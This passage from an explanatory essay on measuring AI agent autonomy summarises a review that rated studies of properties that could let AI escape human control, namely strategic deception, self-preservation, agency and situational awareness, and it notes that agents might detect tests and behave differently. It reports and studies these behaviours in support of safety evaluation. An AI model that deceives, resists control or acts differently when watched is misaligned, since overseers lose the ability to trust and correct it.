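Someone who wasn't involved in the study should then judge how much it supports. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) built a rubric for a related purpose in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help AI systems escape human control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and agency. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments. For each, three raters judged construct validity, content validity and external validity (whether the findings would generalize beyond the experiment) as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient".

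For construct validity, seven assessments were reasonable, 15 called for caution and three were insufficient. No study was rated reasonable for external validity. The researchers concluded that loss of control was "weakly plausible", meaning that the supporting evidence has serious limitations, not that the event is unlikely. The studies tested systems available up to mid-2025, so the conclusion is of little use for judging the much stronger agents of late 2026.

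METR's time horizon paper appears in the review as evidence of agency and received a "caution" on all three kinds of validity. Another METR study received an "insufficient" for construct validity. Uuk and colleagues define agency to include autonomy, effectiveness, goal complexity and generality. Finishing long software tasks covers only part of that definition. Uuk and colleagues also point out that success at such tasks doesn't show that an agent could do dangerous work by itself.

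The rubric has validity problems of its own. Raters settled disagreements by majority vote. They had also seen some of the same AI-generated criticisms of the studies, so they may have agreed more than independent raters would. The verdict on situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in) also depended on how strictly the raters scored. It was "weakly implausible" under the main rules, but could become "weakly plausible" under generous scoring and "highly implausible" under strict scoring. Uuk and colleagues describe their rules for combining ratings as a transparent procedure rather than a validated instrument, because there is no independent standard to check them against.

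The questions behind the ratings are still useful for autonomy scores. A reviewer can ask whether the score's maker defined the construct, compared the score with another measure, ruled out overlap with other constructs and tested a realistic range of agents. A reviewer can also ask whether the agents might have detected the test and behaved differently.

Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that a high rating for external validity may be unattainable for the most dangerous properties, because responsible researchers won't create the danger to see what happens. The permission experiment has the same limit, because no company should give an untested agent real power to delete customer data and then remove all supervision. The strongest evidence about cause will therefore come from sealed copies. Evidence from real deployments will have to come from changes that companies make to permissions and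 supervision for ordinary reasons, with the scores recorded before each change.
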